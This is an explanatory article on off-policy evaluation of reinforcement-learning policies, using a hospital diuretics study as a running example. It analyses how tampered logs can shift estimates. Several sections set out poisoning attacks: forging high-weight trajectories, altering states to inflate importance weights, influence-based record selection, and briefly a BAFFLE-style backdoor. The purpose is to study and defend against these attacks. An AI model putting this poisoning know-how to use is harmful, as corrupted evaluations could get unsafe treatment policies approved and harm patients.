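# Can policy values estimated from logged data be trusted when the data may have been tampered with?

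## How is a policy valued from logged data, and what is decided on that value?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision-making policy would perform, using records collected while a different policy was in charge. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with chains of decisions whose results may show only at the end. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. Running a policy would show how well it performs, but Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, name fields where that is too expensive, too risky or unethical, including robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the use of a partially trained policy on patients "out of the question".

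An evaluation produces one estimated value per policy, usually with a margin of error, and people approve or reject the policy based on that estimate. Someone who wants a bad policy approved therefore only has to shift the estimate, and one way to do that is to change the logged records. How far a changed record can shift the estimate depends on how the estimate is calculated.

### A daily yes-or-no decision

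Loop diuretics make the body shed salt and water. Doctors give these drugs to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs, but doctors differ a good deal in when they start and stop them. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, computed a rule for when to start and stop the drugs from 29,765 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2018. Nobody treated a patient by the rule, so the team had to judge it from records of past stays alone.

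The standard vocabulary fits the case easily. The state is the patient's condition on a given day, which the team boiled down from 243 numbers (vital signs, laboratory results, earlier drugs and so on) to one of 60 categories. The action is to give the drug that day or to withhold it. The reward is a score for how things went: zero on every day until the end, then +100 if the patient left alive and −100 if the patient died. A trajectory is the record of one stay from start to finish, with its states, actions and rewards in order, and a pile of such trajectories makes up the logged data. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Lee and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward eight steps away still counts for about 92 per cent of its face value. Add up the discounted rewards of one trajectory and the result is its return. The policy value is the average return that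 the policy π would produce over the whole population of patients, for stays of H steps:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big]$$

The behaviour policy, π_b, produced the logged data. Here it is the combined habits of the hospital's clinicians. Nobody had written these habits down, so Lee and colleagues estimated π_b by counting how often clinicians gave the drug in each state. The evaluation policy, π_e, is the new rule being valued. It left the choice to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states, agreed with the majority of them in 22, and differed sharply from them in 2.

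The team tested the rule on 6,805 stays from 2019 that they had not used to build it. For patients who passed through one of the two divergent states, they estimated that the rule would cut mortality from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval on the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. They calculated the 2.2 per cent figure by reweighting patients whom clinicians had treated as they saw fit, rather than by observing a group treated under the rule.

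### Importance sampling

Reweighting counts each trajectory in proportion to its importance weight, which is its probability under π_e divided by its probability under π_b. A logged stay that is twice as likely under the new rule as it was under the clinicians counts double.

Both probabilities contain factors that nobody knows, above all how a patient's body responds to a treatment. But the response to a drug does not depend on who chose it. Those factors are the same above and below the line, they cancel, and only the action probabilities remain. For trajectory i, up to step t:

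$$\rho^{i}_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a^i_k\mid s^i_k)}{\pi_b(a^i_k\mid s^i_k)}$$

When π_b is unknown, the usual remedy is to estimate it from the same data and use the estimate in its place, as the textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes.

With n trajectories and G_i for the return of trajectory i, ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight and takes the average:

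$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^i_{1:H}\,G_i$$

If the behaviour policy is known and the trajectories really came from it, this estimator is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over repeated datasets. However, its variance can be high because the weight is a product with one factor per step. Jiang and Li note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

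Per-decision importance sampling trims the product. A reward on day two cannot depend on what a doctor does on day five, so each reward needs only the weight of the actions up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^i_{1:t}\,r^i_t$$

This estimator is still unbiased. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proves that each term in its sum varies no more than the matching term in the ordinary estimator. The total can still vary more because the terms are correlated, so its variance is often lower but not guaranteed to be.

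Weighted importance sampling (WIS), the method Lee and colleagues relied on, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\rho^i_{1:H}\,G_i}{\sum_{i}\rho^i_{1:H}}$$

The normalised weights are the weights divided by their sum. They add up to one, which reduces the variance but adds some bias towards the behaviour policy's value. With a single trajectory, the normalised weight is 1 whatever the new policy is, so the estimate is just the logged return, which estimates the behaviour policy's value. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this pattern for a related estimator, whose expected estimate shifts from the behaviour policy's value towards the new policy's as trajectories accumulate.

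Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS) combines the two changes and normalises separately at every step:

$$\hat V_{\text{CPDIS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_i\rho^i_{1:t}\,r^i_t}{\sum_i\rho^i_{1:t}}$$

### Three trajectories by hand

Suppose the drug decision comes up on two consecutive days. In every state, the clinicians' policy π_b gives the drug with probability 0.5, and the new rule gives it with probability 0.8. Each day with the drug multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each day without it multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9, and the rewards are made up for this example.

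| Trajectory | Day 1 | Day 2 | Return | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | drug, reward 2 | drug, reward 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 |
| B | drug, reward 0 | no drug, reward 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
| C | no drug, reward 1 | no drug, reward 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The plain average of the returns, (11 + 9 + 1)/3 = 7, estimates the value of what the clinicians were already doing. For the new rule, the weighted returns are 28.16, 5.76 and 0.16, which add up to 34.08. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of trajectories and gives 34.08/3 = 11.36. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights and gives 34.08/3.36 = 10.14.

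The ordinary estimate is higher than any return in the data, which can happen because the weights add up to 3.36, more than the number of trajectories, which is three. The weighted estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns.

The per-decision versions treat the days separately. On day one, the weights are 1.6, 1.6 and 0.4, and the weighted rewards total 3.6. On day two, the weighted and discounted rewards total 28.8. Per-decision importance sampling gives (3.6 + 28.8)/3 = 10.80, and the consistent weighted form gives 3.6/3.6 + 28.8/3.36 = 9.57. Four accepted formulas therefore give estimates from 9.57 to 11.36 using the same three patients' records, which contain no errors.

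### Direct methods

In its basic form, a direct method fits a function to the logged data and computes the policy value from that function, without using importance weights. The function is usually the action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the evaluation policy. Some direct methods instead fit a model of the patient and simulate the evaluation policy in it.

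One method of this type is Bellman residual minimisation. It matters here because it is among the five estimators that Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, attacked, in work that first appeared in 2022. They describe each state and action by a list of numbers φ(s, a), the features, and take Q to be a weighted sum of them, Q̂(s, a) = φ(s, a)·η. The fitting has to find the coefficients η. It uses a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of acting now must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the patient ends up. For one logged step from s to s′ the mismatch, or residual, is

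$$\hat Q(s,a)-\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The method picks the η that minimizes the weighted sum of squared residuals. Since the residual is linear in η, this is a least-squares regression. The policy value is then the average of Q̂ over starting states, with the actions drawn from the evaluation policy.

Direct methods tend to vary less from dataset to dataset than importance sampling does, but they are biased if no choice of η can represent the true Q. Jiang and Li stress that one generally cannot work out the size of this bias from the data, and for this reason they call regression-based estimates "not trustworthy". That seems harsh given how well such methods do in benchmarks, though a hospital has no known true value to check the estimate against, as a benchmark does.

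### Doubly robust methods

A doubly robust method starts from a fitted value function and uses importance weights to correct it with the rewards in the log. Jiang and Li define it by working backwards from the last step. Write ρ_t for the ratio at step t alone, and V̂(s) for the average of Q̂(s, a) over the evaluation policy's actions. Start from zero after the final step, and at each earlier step compute

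$$V_{\text{DR}}^{H+1-t}=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\Big(r_t+\gamma V_{\text{DR}}^{H-t}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The superscript is the number of steps remaining. The term in brackets is the difference between what followed in the log and what the fitted function predicted. When the predictions are good, this difference is small, so even large weights have little effect on the estimate. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

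In the example, suppose an earlier dataset gave fitted values of 8 for the drug and 7 for no drug on day one, and 8 and 6 on day two. Under the new rule, V̂ is then 7.8 on day one and 7.6 on day two, and a direct method would give 7.8 as its estimate. For trajectory A, day two gives 7.6 + 1.6 × (10 − 8) = 10.8, and day one gives 7.8 + 1.6 × (2 + 0.9 × 10.8 − 8) = 13.75. Trajectories B and C come to 8.25 and 7.27. The doubly robust estimate is the average of the three, 9.76, so using the logged rewards raises the estimate by about two points from the direct method's 7.8.

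When the estimator is unrolled into a sum, the correction at each step contains r_t − Q̂(s_t, a_t) + γV̂(s_{t+1}), as in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019). The formula in Lobo and colleagues' paper appears to contain an error. It uses the value of the current state where the discounted value of the next state belongs, and it doesn't discount later corrections. Taken literally, it would count the rewards twice whenever the fitted function was exact. The printed formula doesn't show whether their code has the same error.

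The weighted doubly robust estimator of Thomas and Brunskill replaces the raw weights with normalised ones at each step. "Doubly robust" means only that the estimate stays good if either the fitted function is accurate or the behaviour policy is known, and does not imply protection against false records.

### From the estimate to a decision

The simplest rule is to deploy the new policy if its estimated value is higher than that of current practice. In the example, every estimate for the new policy is above 7, so it would be deployed.

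Jiang and Li describe a more careful rule. For each candidate policy, the analyst computes a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus C standard errors, where a larger C means more caution. The analyst then chooses the candidate with the highest bound, or keeps the current policy if no bound exceeds its value. The ordinary estimate of 11.36 has a standard error of about 8.55, so even with C = 1 the lower bound is 2.81. This is below the current policy's value of 7, so the clinicians keep that policy, whereas under the less careful rule the same three records would lead them to adopt the new one.

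Either rule can fail in two ways. If the estimate is too high, people may approve a bad policy, which harms patients. If it is too low, people may reject a good policy, and patients continue to receive the worse treatment. The second error is harder to notice because nobody sees the outcomes the rejected policy would have produced. Lobo and colleagues design their attack to cause either error, with the attacker choosing whether to push the estimate up or down.

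A more cautious rule accepts fewer bad policies but rejects more good ones. Jiang and Li tested their rule on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the candidate policies were mostly good, C = 0 gave the best results, because any caution meant rejecting improvements. They then deliberately produced candidates worse than the current policy, and the rule became less safe as C shrank. The right C therefore depends on how good the candidates are, which is largely what the evaluation was meant to find out.

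### Errors that need no tampering

An estimate can be badly wrong even when every record is true. Voloshin and colleagues compared thirty-three methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently best. All of them were less accurate over long horizons, especially those that depend on importance weights. They were also less accurate when the policy being valued differed greatly from the behaviour policy, which generated the data. When the behaviour policy was poorly estimated, importance sampling and doubly robust methods could be less accurate than simple direct methods.

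High variance is the easiest of these problems to see, and more data of the same kind usually reduces it. In the worked example, trajectory A has 76 per cent of the total weight. Analysts often summarise this kind of imbalance with an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 1.6 trajectories out of 3. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of figure to measure how much confidence an estimate deserves.

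Importance sampling needs adequate coverage, meaning that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action the evaluation policy might take. Thomas and Brunskill list this condition as standard. If clinicians never withheld the drug in some state, no logged trajectory shows what happens when they do, and more records from the same clinicians will not fill the gap. A direct method will still estimate a value for that state, but only by extrapolating from other states.

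Hidden confounding is the hardest to rule out. It arises when something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a doctor sees at the bedside that a patient is failing and starts a drug early, but the patient dies. The log contains the drug and the death but not what the doctor saw, so the drug looks harmful. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, faced this problem with a rule that would start vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, where clinicians had started it in 31 per cent. As one check, they repeated the analysis with an outcome that no treatment should affect: whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. They also computed E-values, which measure how sensitive an association is to an unmeasured confounder (as defined in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians). Such checks can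 make hidden confounding less plausible but cannot exclude it.

In all of these cases, what the log records is accurate, and the error enters when somebody draws a conclusion from it. Tampering introduces error earlier, by making the logged states, actions or rewards themselves false. Every formula above assumes that the trajectories are a sample of what the behaviour policy did and what followed, and after tampering they no longer are.

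## Who could alter the logged data, and at what point?

On one day of a hospital stay in the diuretics study, a monitor measures the patient's blood pressure, a doctor writes a note, and hospital software stores both in a database. Months or years later, an analyst extracts the record of the stay, cleans it, and assigns each day a state and a reward. Other research groups may receive a copy of the finished dataset, and someone finally runs the OPE code on it. False data can enter at any of these points, but each point gives different people access to different parts of the trajectory.

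### From the bedside to the estimate

At the source, states and actions are the most vulnerable to tampering. A clinician can record a dose that nobody gave, perhaps to hide a mistake or raise a bill. Someone can also interfere with what a sensor measures without touching the record, for example by heating a thermometer in a chemical plant. The database then stores the false reading exactly as it arrived. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of attacks on AI agents, treats this as a separate threat, in which the attacker alters the environment that produces the trajectories but has no direct access to the trajectories.

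Once the record is in the database, anyone with permission to edit it can change any part of the trajectory, including the outcome, long after the patient has gone home. Outsiders may also gain access. In a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) list unencrypted transmission of health data, the network links used for sharing, and cloud storage as weak points. They discuss these mainly as privacy risks, but an outsider who can read unencrypted data on a link may also be able to change it.

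The analyst who extracts and cleans the data decides which stays to keep, and can therefore distort the estimate without falsifying any record. In the three-trajectory example, suppose the analyst drops trajectory C, the record of the patient with the poor outcome, as an outlier. The ordinary importance sampling estimate rises from 11.36 to 16.96, mostly because the formula now divides by two instead of three. The weighted estimate rises only from 10.14 to 10.60.

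Rewards are easiest to change at the point where someone calculates them. In the diuretics study, an analyst could reward failed treatment by giving patients discharged to a hospice the same reward as patients who recovered, and one line of code would do this for every such patient. Lei and colleagues describe a simpler change, in which a rival flips a reward from +1 to −1.

Whoever publishes or maintains a shared dataset can alter or invent whole trajectories, and everyone who downloads the file then uses them. The last step, running the OPE code, doesn't change the records, but the team that built the policy often runs it, and that team has the most to gain from a high estimate. It can also get one without forging anything, by trying several accepted formulas and reporting the highest result.

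### Three kinds of attacker

To measure the damage, researchers must first choose an attack model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. They decide whether the attacker changes existing records or adds new ones, what fraction of the records the attacker may alter (the corrupted share), and how much any single record may change (the perturbation limit).

Lobo and colleagues let the attacker change existing records. Write x₁ to x_m for the recorded steps and V̂ for the estimator, including whatever it has to fit first, such as the behaviour policy. The attacker looks for the changes δ that solve

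$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m}\ \hat V(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_m+\delta_m)-\hat V(x_1,\dots,x_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|\le b,\quad \#\{i:\delta_i\ne 0\}\le c\,m$$

where b is the perturbation limit and c the corrupted share. An attacker who wants a good policy rejected reverses the sign of the difference.

The bound b is meant to keep altered records from standing out. Lobo and colleagues set it at up to one σ, the root-mean-square distance between two states in the log. At one σ, the attacker can move a record about as far as one typical state lies from another, which is a large change for one meant to go unnoticed. They also changed only the state features, the numbers that the estimator receives, which came from an inner layer of a trained neural network. Someone at the bedside would have to find a blood pressure or laboratory value that produces the wanted features, and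 there may not be one. The attack therefore suits someone who handles the data after extraction better than it suits a clinician.

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the attacker add k fabricated trajectories to n real ones, so the corrupted share is k/(n + k). They set no perturbation limit, and a fabricated trajectory may contain anything the behaviour policy could have produced. Because nobody knows exactly how the environment responds, an analyst cannot easily tell a fabricated trajectory from a rare event. An attacker who replaces real trajectories has the same choice of what to fabricate once the originals are removed.

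Ozisik and Thomas consider an attacker who wants a bad policy to pass a safety test, which applies the lower-confidence-bound rule to a single new policy. They do not consider attackers who want a good policy to fail, because that failure lets no bad policy through. They assume the attacker knows everything that goes into the test, but the attack requires less information. The attacker adds copies of one trajectory with the largest possible importance weight and the best possible return, and can work out that weight from the episode length, the new policy and the policy that collected the data.

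Papers on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a new policy from logged data, more often assume a malicious data provider. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) treat anyone who can alter and publish a dataset as a possible attacker. Their attack plants a backdoor: the learned policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small sign by the road, and then acts badly. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that uses no trigger and instead erases rare patterns of behaviour from the data. They criticise earlier studies for giving attackers elevated privileges, and report that their attack kept 86 per cent of its effect when the attacker had access to only 1 per cent of the data.

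| | Lobo and colleagues | Ozisik and Thomas | Gong and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | estimated policy value | safety test | learned policy | learned policy |
| Method | change states in existing records | add whole trajectories | add a trigger to states, reward bad actions | change existing records |
| Amount | 0 to 10% of steps | 1 to about 150 trajectories, added to 1,500 | 10% of the data | 1% of the data |
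| Perturbation limit | up to σ | none | small trigger | 5% |
| Knowledge | data, evaluation policy, discount factor, fitting methods | data, both policies, all settings of the test | dataset only | some or all of the data, plus a policy the attacker trains on it |

Lobo and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge by saying this is common in healthcare, where teams often publish their models so that others can vet them. But publishing a model only lets outsiders learn the evaluation policy; it doesn't let them edit the log. A data provider can edit the log, but will often have released it before anyone has designed the evaluation policy. An insider at the institution that runs the evaluation is the most likely to have both knowledge of the policy and access to the log. A provider could train a substitute for the unknown policy, as Zhou and colleagues' attacker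 does, but their results concern policy learning and don't show how well this would work against OPE. More recently, *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) studies a malicious supplier of robot data who has full access to the victim's model, which the paper concedes is a strong assumption.

### Would anybody do this?

Lobo and colleagues report no real attack on an off-policy estimate, and none of the fraud cases below was aimed at one. This gives some support to the view that nobody would go to the trouble, but it is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one would produce an ordinary-looking estimate.

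People do falsify health records for other reasons, though. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes to get higher government payments (HHS OIG, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, 2026). The allegations covered 2009 to 2018 and included pressure on physicians to alter records after visits (Bloomberg Law, *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement*, 2026). One whistleblower alleged that doctors amended files, often months later, to add diagnoses they had not treated or that did not exist (KFF Health News, *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*, 2026). Kaiser did not admit liability (Bloomberg Government, *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations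 for $556 Million*, 2026).

Diagnoses are usually part of the state recorded in the log. If the allegations are right, some patients' files made them look sicker than they were. A log built from those files would make outcomes look too good for patients of a given severity. Whether that raises or lowers the estimated value of a new policy depends on which treatments the patients with exaggerated diagnoses received.

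Federal prosecutors in Houston charged one transplant surgeon, who had authorised access, with making false statements in patients' medical records that left the patients unable to receive liver offers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, 2026). The indictment covers five patients between March 2023 and March 2024 and gives no motive, and the surgeon's lawyer says that everything he did was lawful and in good faith (CBS News, *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants*, 2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records* (2026) cites federal inspection documents in which he admitted taking "shortcuts" by altering records in the national transplant database. The case was still before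 the court in August 2026 (Click2Houston, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*, 2026).

Some of the entries were reportedly absurd. Law & Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* (2026), citing earlier reporting by The New York Times, reports that one patient's file was set to accept a liver only from a 300-pound toddler. Attack models limit the size of a perturbation because they assume that large changes would attract attention, but such changes may go unnoticed in a database that nobody checks for impossible values.

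The closest match to adding fabricated trajectories comes from a drug trial. Weaver (2026), in *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, reported in November that a Florida doctor and several research staff had been found guilty of falsifying trial data. According to Jane (2026), in *Florida doctor and three clinical research coordinators convicted*, a secondary account based on the Justice Department's, they used the identity documents of people who never took part in an asthma trial, paid others to take the tests, and filed the results under the invented participants. They did this for the sponsor's payments, and nothing in Jane's account suggests that they cared whether the drug looked good or bad.

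The evidence of tampering is weaker for sensors. Ozisik and Thomas cite laboratory attacks by researchers on the cameras and other sensors of self-driving cars.

These cases make it plausible that someone would have the access and willingness to alter logged data, but the motive to shift an off-policy estimate remains hypothetical. That motive would be stronger if a company's permission to sell its product depended on the estimate.

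### Errors that nobody intended

Ozisik and Thomas accept that most anomalies in data are not caused by attackers, but argue that an algorithm that withstands the worst possible changes will also withstand accidents. Their examples of accidents include car sensors that fail in bad weather and software that may misread a drug or a patient's name in doctors' handwritten notes, which researchers have used to build training data for sepsis treatment.

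The argument holds only for accidents within the limits assumed for the attacker. A unit error in the extraction code that affects every patient is not covered by protection against k false trajectories. A misplaced decimal point can change a value too much for a method that protects only against small changes.

Even when accidental errors stay within the budget, a worst-case result can greatly overstate their danger, because they rarely fall where they do most harm. Ozisik and Thomas compare the 49 fabricated trajectories that defeated one safety test to a morning's data from a wrongly set insulin pump. For the comparison to hold, the pump would have to log 49 trajectories that each pair the dose settings that most favour the new policy with the best possible outcome.

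In Lobo and colleagues' experiments, random changes to randomly chosen records caused no significant error in the estimated policy value. Even a deliberate attack had little effect when it aimed to worsen the estimator's fit rather than to shift that value.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern for policy learning when they trained a simulated walking robot on altered data. In one setting, random noise reduced the learned policy's return by 15 per cent. Changes in a harmful direction reduced it by 43 per cent when made to randomly chosen records, and by 75 per cent when made to the records with the largest Bellman residuals. Their technical report deserves some caution, since they credit *BAFFLE* to the wrong people. But random noise was far less harmful than their best attack with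 three of the four learning algorithms they tried, and the gap was smaller with the fourth.

The choice of records does not always matter much. In Lobo and colleagues' simulations of cancer and HIV treatment, changes designed to distort the estimate did nearly as much damage when made to randomly chosen records as to carefully chosen ones, possibly because all the records there had similar influence on the estimate. A miscalibrated sensor shifts all its readings the same way, and if that direction happens to be harmful, its effect could be closer to that of an attack than the effect of random noise is.

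## Why can a few altered records change the estimate so much?

In a plain average of 1,000 returns between 0 and 1, changing one record shifts the result by at most 0.001. One record can change an off-policy estimate by much more. Importance sampling can weight some trajectories hundreds of times as heavily as others, and in a direct method, one record can determine the fitted value of a state that many patients pass through.

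### One forged trajectory among a thousand

In this example, a log contains 1,000 unaltered trajectories, each ten steps long, with returns between 0 and 1. Their importance weights average 1, as expected when the behaviour policy is known. Ordinary and weighted importance sampling both estimate the new policy's value at 0.30. The weights therefore add up to 1,000 and the weighted returns to 300.

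An attacker now adds one trajectory with a return of 1, in which every action is twice as likely under the evaluation policy as under the behaviour policy. Its weight is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024, and the estimates become

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{300+1024}{1001}\approx 1.32,\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{300+1024}{1000+1024}\approx 0.65$$

The ordinary estimate of 1.32 is obviously wrong, because no return exceeds 1. The weighted estimate of 0.65 looks plausible, although it is more than twice the estimate from the untampered data and the forged trajectory accounts for 51 per cent of the total weight. The forgery raises the average weight from 1 to 2.02, which might make an analyst who checked it suspicious, but the average also fluctuates in untampered data when trajectories are long.

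The forged trajectory need not look strange either. If clinicians chose each of its ten actions with probability 0.4 and the new policy with probability 0.8, clinicians would produce the same sequence about once in 9,500 stays. An untampered log of 1,000 stays would contain such a trajectory about one time in ten. Rare trajectories like this cause the ordinary variance problem of importance sampling. In untampered data some of them end badly, and with enough data the good and bad endings balance, but the attacker adds only trajectories that end well.

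The damage depends heavily on the number of steps in the forged trajectory. The table changes only that number, with the honest data's totals fixed and a ratio of 2 at each step, as before.

| Steps | Weight of the forged trajectory | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 33.0 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048 | 0.999 |

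At five steps the forgery hardly matters, and at twenty it has replaced the data.

An attacker who wants a good policy rejected would give the forged trajectory a return of 0. At ten steps, the weighted estimate then falls from 0.30 to 0.15, while the ordinary estimate stays at 0.30, because a return of zero adds nothing to its sum however large the weight. In this example, forgery can raise or lower the weighted estimate but can only raise the ordinary one. With per-decision importance sampling, the effect also depends on when the reward comes. A forged reward of 1 at the tenth step still has a weight of 1,024, but at the first step its weight is only 2, and the estimate would rise to 0.302.

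### Influence function and breakdown point

Statisticians had studied how strongly one observation can pull an estimate long before anyone applied the question to OPE. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces one of the main tools to his thesis of 1968. This tool is the influence function, and Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Mix a tiny share ε of observations with the value x into a population F, and see how fast the estimate T changes:

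$$\text{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ_x stands for a population in which every observation equals x. For a plain mean, the influence function is x minus the mean. For a trajectory with weight ρ and return G, added to honest data whose weights average 1, it works out as

$$\text{IF}_{\text{IS}}=\rho\,G-V,\qquad \text{IF}_{\text{WIS}}=\rho\,(G-V)$$

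A trajectory's influence on both the ordinary and the weighted importance sampling estimates grows in proportion to its weight. But a trajectory whose return is close to the current estimate V has almost no influence on the weighted estimate, whatever its weight, though it can still shift the ordinary one.

A derivative is accurate only for small changes. In the ten-step example, the influence function predicts that the forged trajectory will raise the weighted estimate by 1,024 × 0.7/1,001, or about 0.72, but the actual rise is 0.35. The forged weight is so large that it also inflates the total by which the formula divides. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, avoid this problem by computing exactly what happens when somebody removes a trajectory. For weighted importance sampling,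 where W is the sum of all the weights, removing trajectory j changes the estimate by

$$\frac{\rho_j}{W-\rho_j}\,\big(\hat V_{\text{WIS}}-G_j\big)$$

With the forged trajectory's numbers, this is 1.024 × (0.654 − 1) = −0.354, which takes the estimate back to 0.30. Gottesman and colleagues also found that three importance sampling estimators, applied to the same simulated cancer data, each had a different set of most influential trajectories. The best record to attack therefore depends on which estimator the analyst uses.

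The breakdown point is the smallest share of records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far when an attacker may write anything in them. For a mean of unbounded numbers, one record is enough. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, makes the same point with a population in which a share ε comes from an unknown source. That source may have any mean, so the overall mean can be wrong by any amount. An attacker would have to falsify half the records to move a median arbitrarily far, but a policy value is a mean, and the median return generally estimates a different quantity.

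This definition of the breakdown point needs adjusting for a weighted estimate, which can never leave the range of the returns. The statistician Gather discusses how the breakdown point depends on the metric used to define it. A sensible version here would be the number of records needed to push the estimate to the end of its range. At twenty steps, one forged trajectory in 1,001 pushes it almost to the end.

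The influence function is suited to small changes in the data, like those Lobo and colleagues study. Ozisik and Thomas found two safety tests extremely sensitive to even a few fabricated trajectories, and the breakdown point is better suited to that kind of tampering.

### Altered states change the weights of honest trajectories

So far we have assumed that the behaviour policy is known. When an analyst estimates it from the log, an attacker can change a trajectory's weight without altering that trajectory.

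Suppose a log holds 1,000 daily records for one state, and clinicians gave the drug in 500 of them, so the estimated probability of giving it is 0.5. An attacker changes the recorded state in 200 of the drug records, so that they count towards some other state. The analyst now sees the drug in 300 of 800 records and estimates 0.375. If the new rule gives the drug with probability 0.8, the ratio for a day with the drug rises from 1.6 to 2.13. For an unaltered stay with ten days in this state and the drug given on every day, the weight rises from about 110 to about 1,950.

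Checking whether the ratios average 1 would not reveal this. The analyst estimated the behaviour policy from the same altered records, so the ratios over the 800 records that remain in the state still average exactly 1.

Lobo and colleagues estimated the behaviour policy by logistic regression, which uses one set of coefficients for all states. An altered record can then shift the estimated probabilities even in states unlike its own. To find the records worth altering, they computed an influence score for each one, the rate at which the estimated value changes when the record changes slightly. With x_i for the record and θ for everything the estimator has to fit, the score has two parts:

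$$I_i=\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_i}$$

A record affects the estimate directly, and also by changing fitted quantities, such as the behaviour policy, which in turn change the weights of other trajectories.

An attacker would have to refit the estimator about 10⁸⁵ times to check every way of choosing 50 records out of 1,000. Lobo and colleagues avoid this search by using the scores to approximate the total shift in the estimate. They multiply each record's score by the change made to that record and add up the results. The attacker then picks the records with the largest scores and moves each one as far as the perturbation limit allows, in the direction given by its score. This approximation may miss the worst possible attack, so the damage found this way is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

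Analysts often try to limit weights by setting a floor on the estimated behaviour probabilities. Lobo and colleagues used a floor of 0.01, so no single ratio could exceed 100. But a trajectory's weight is the product of its ratios, so over the 50 steps of their HIV simulation it could still reach 100 to the power of 50, a 1 followed by 100 zeros. An attacker can also inflate the weight without bringing the probabilities near the floor. If tampering lowers the estimated probability of each logged action from 0.9 to 0.6, every ratio grows by half, and after 50 steps the weight is about 640 million times as large. Capping the weight of the whole trajectory does limit the product, but it introduces some bias.

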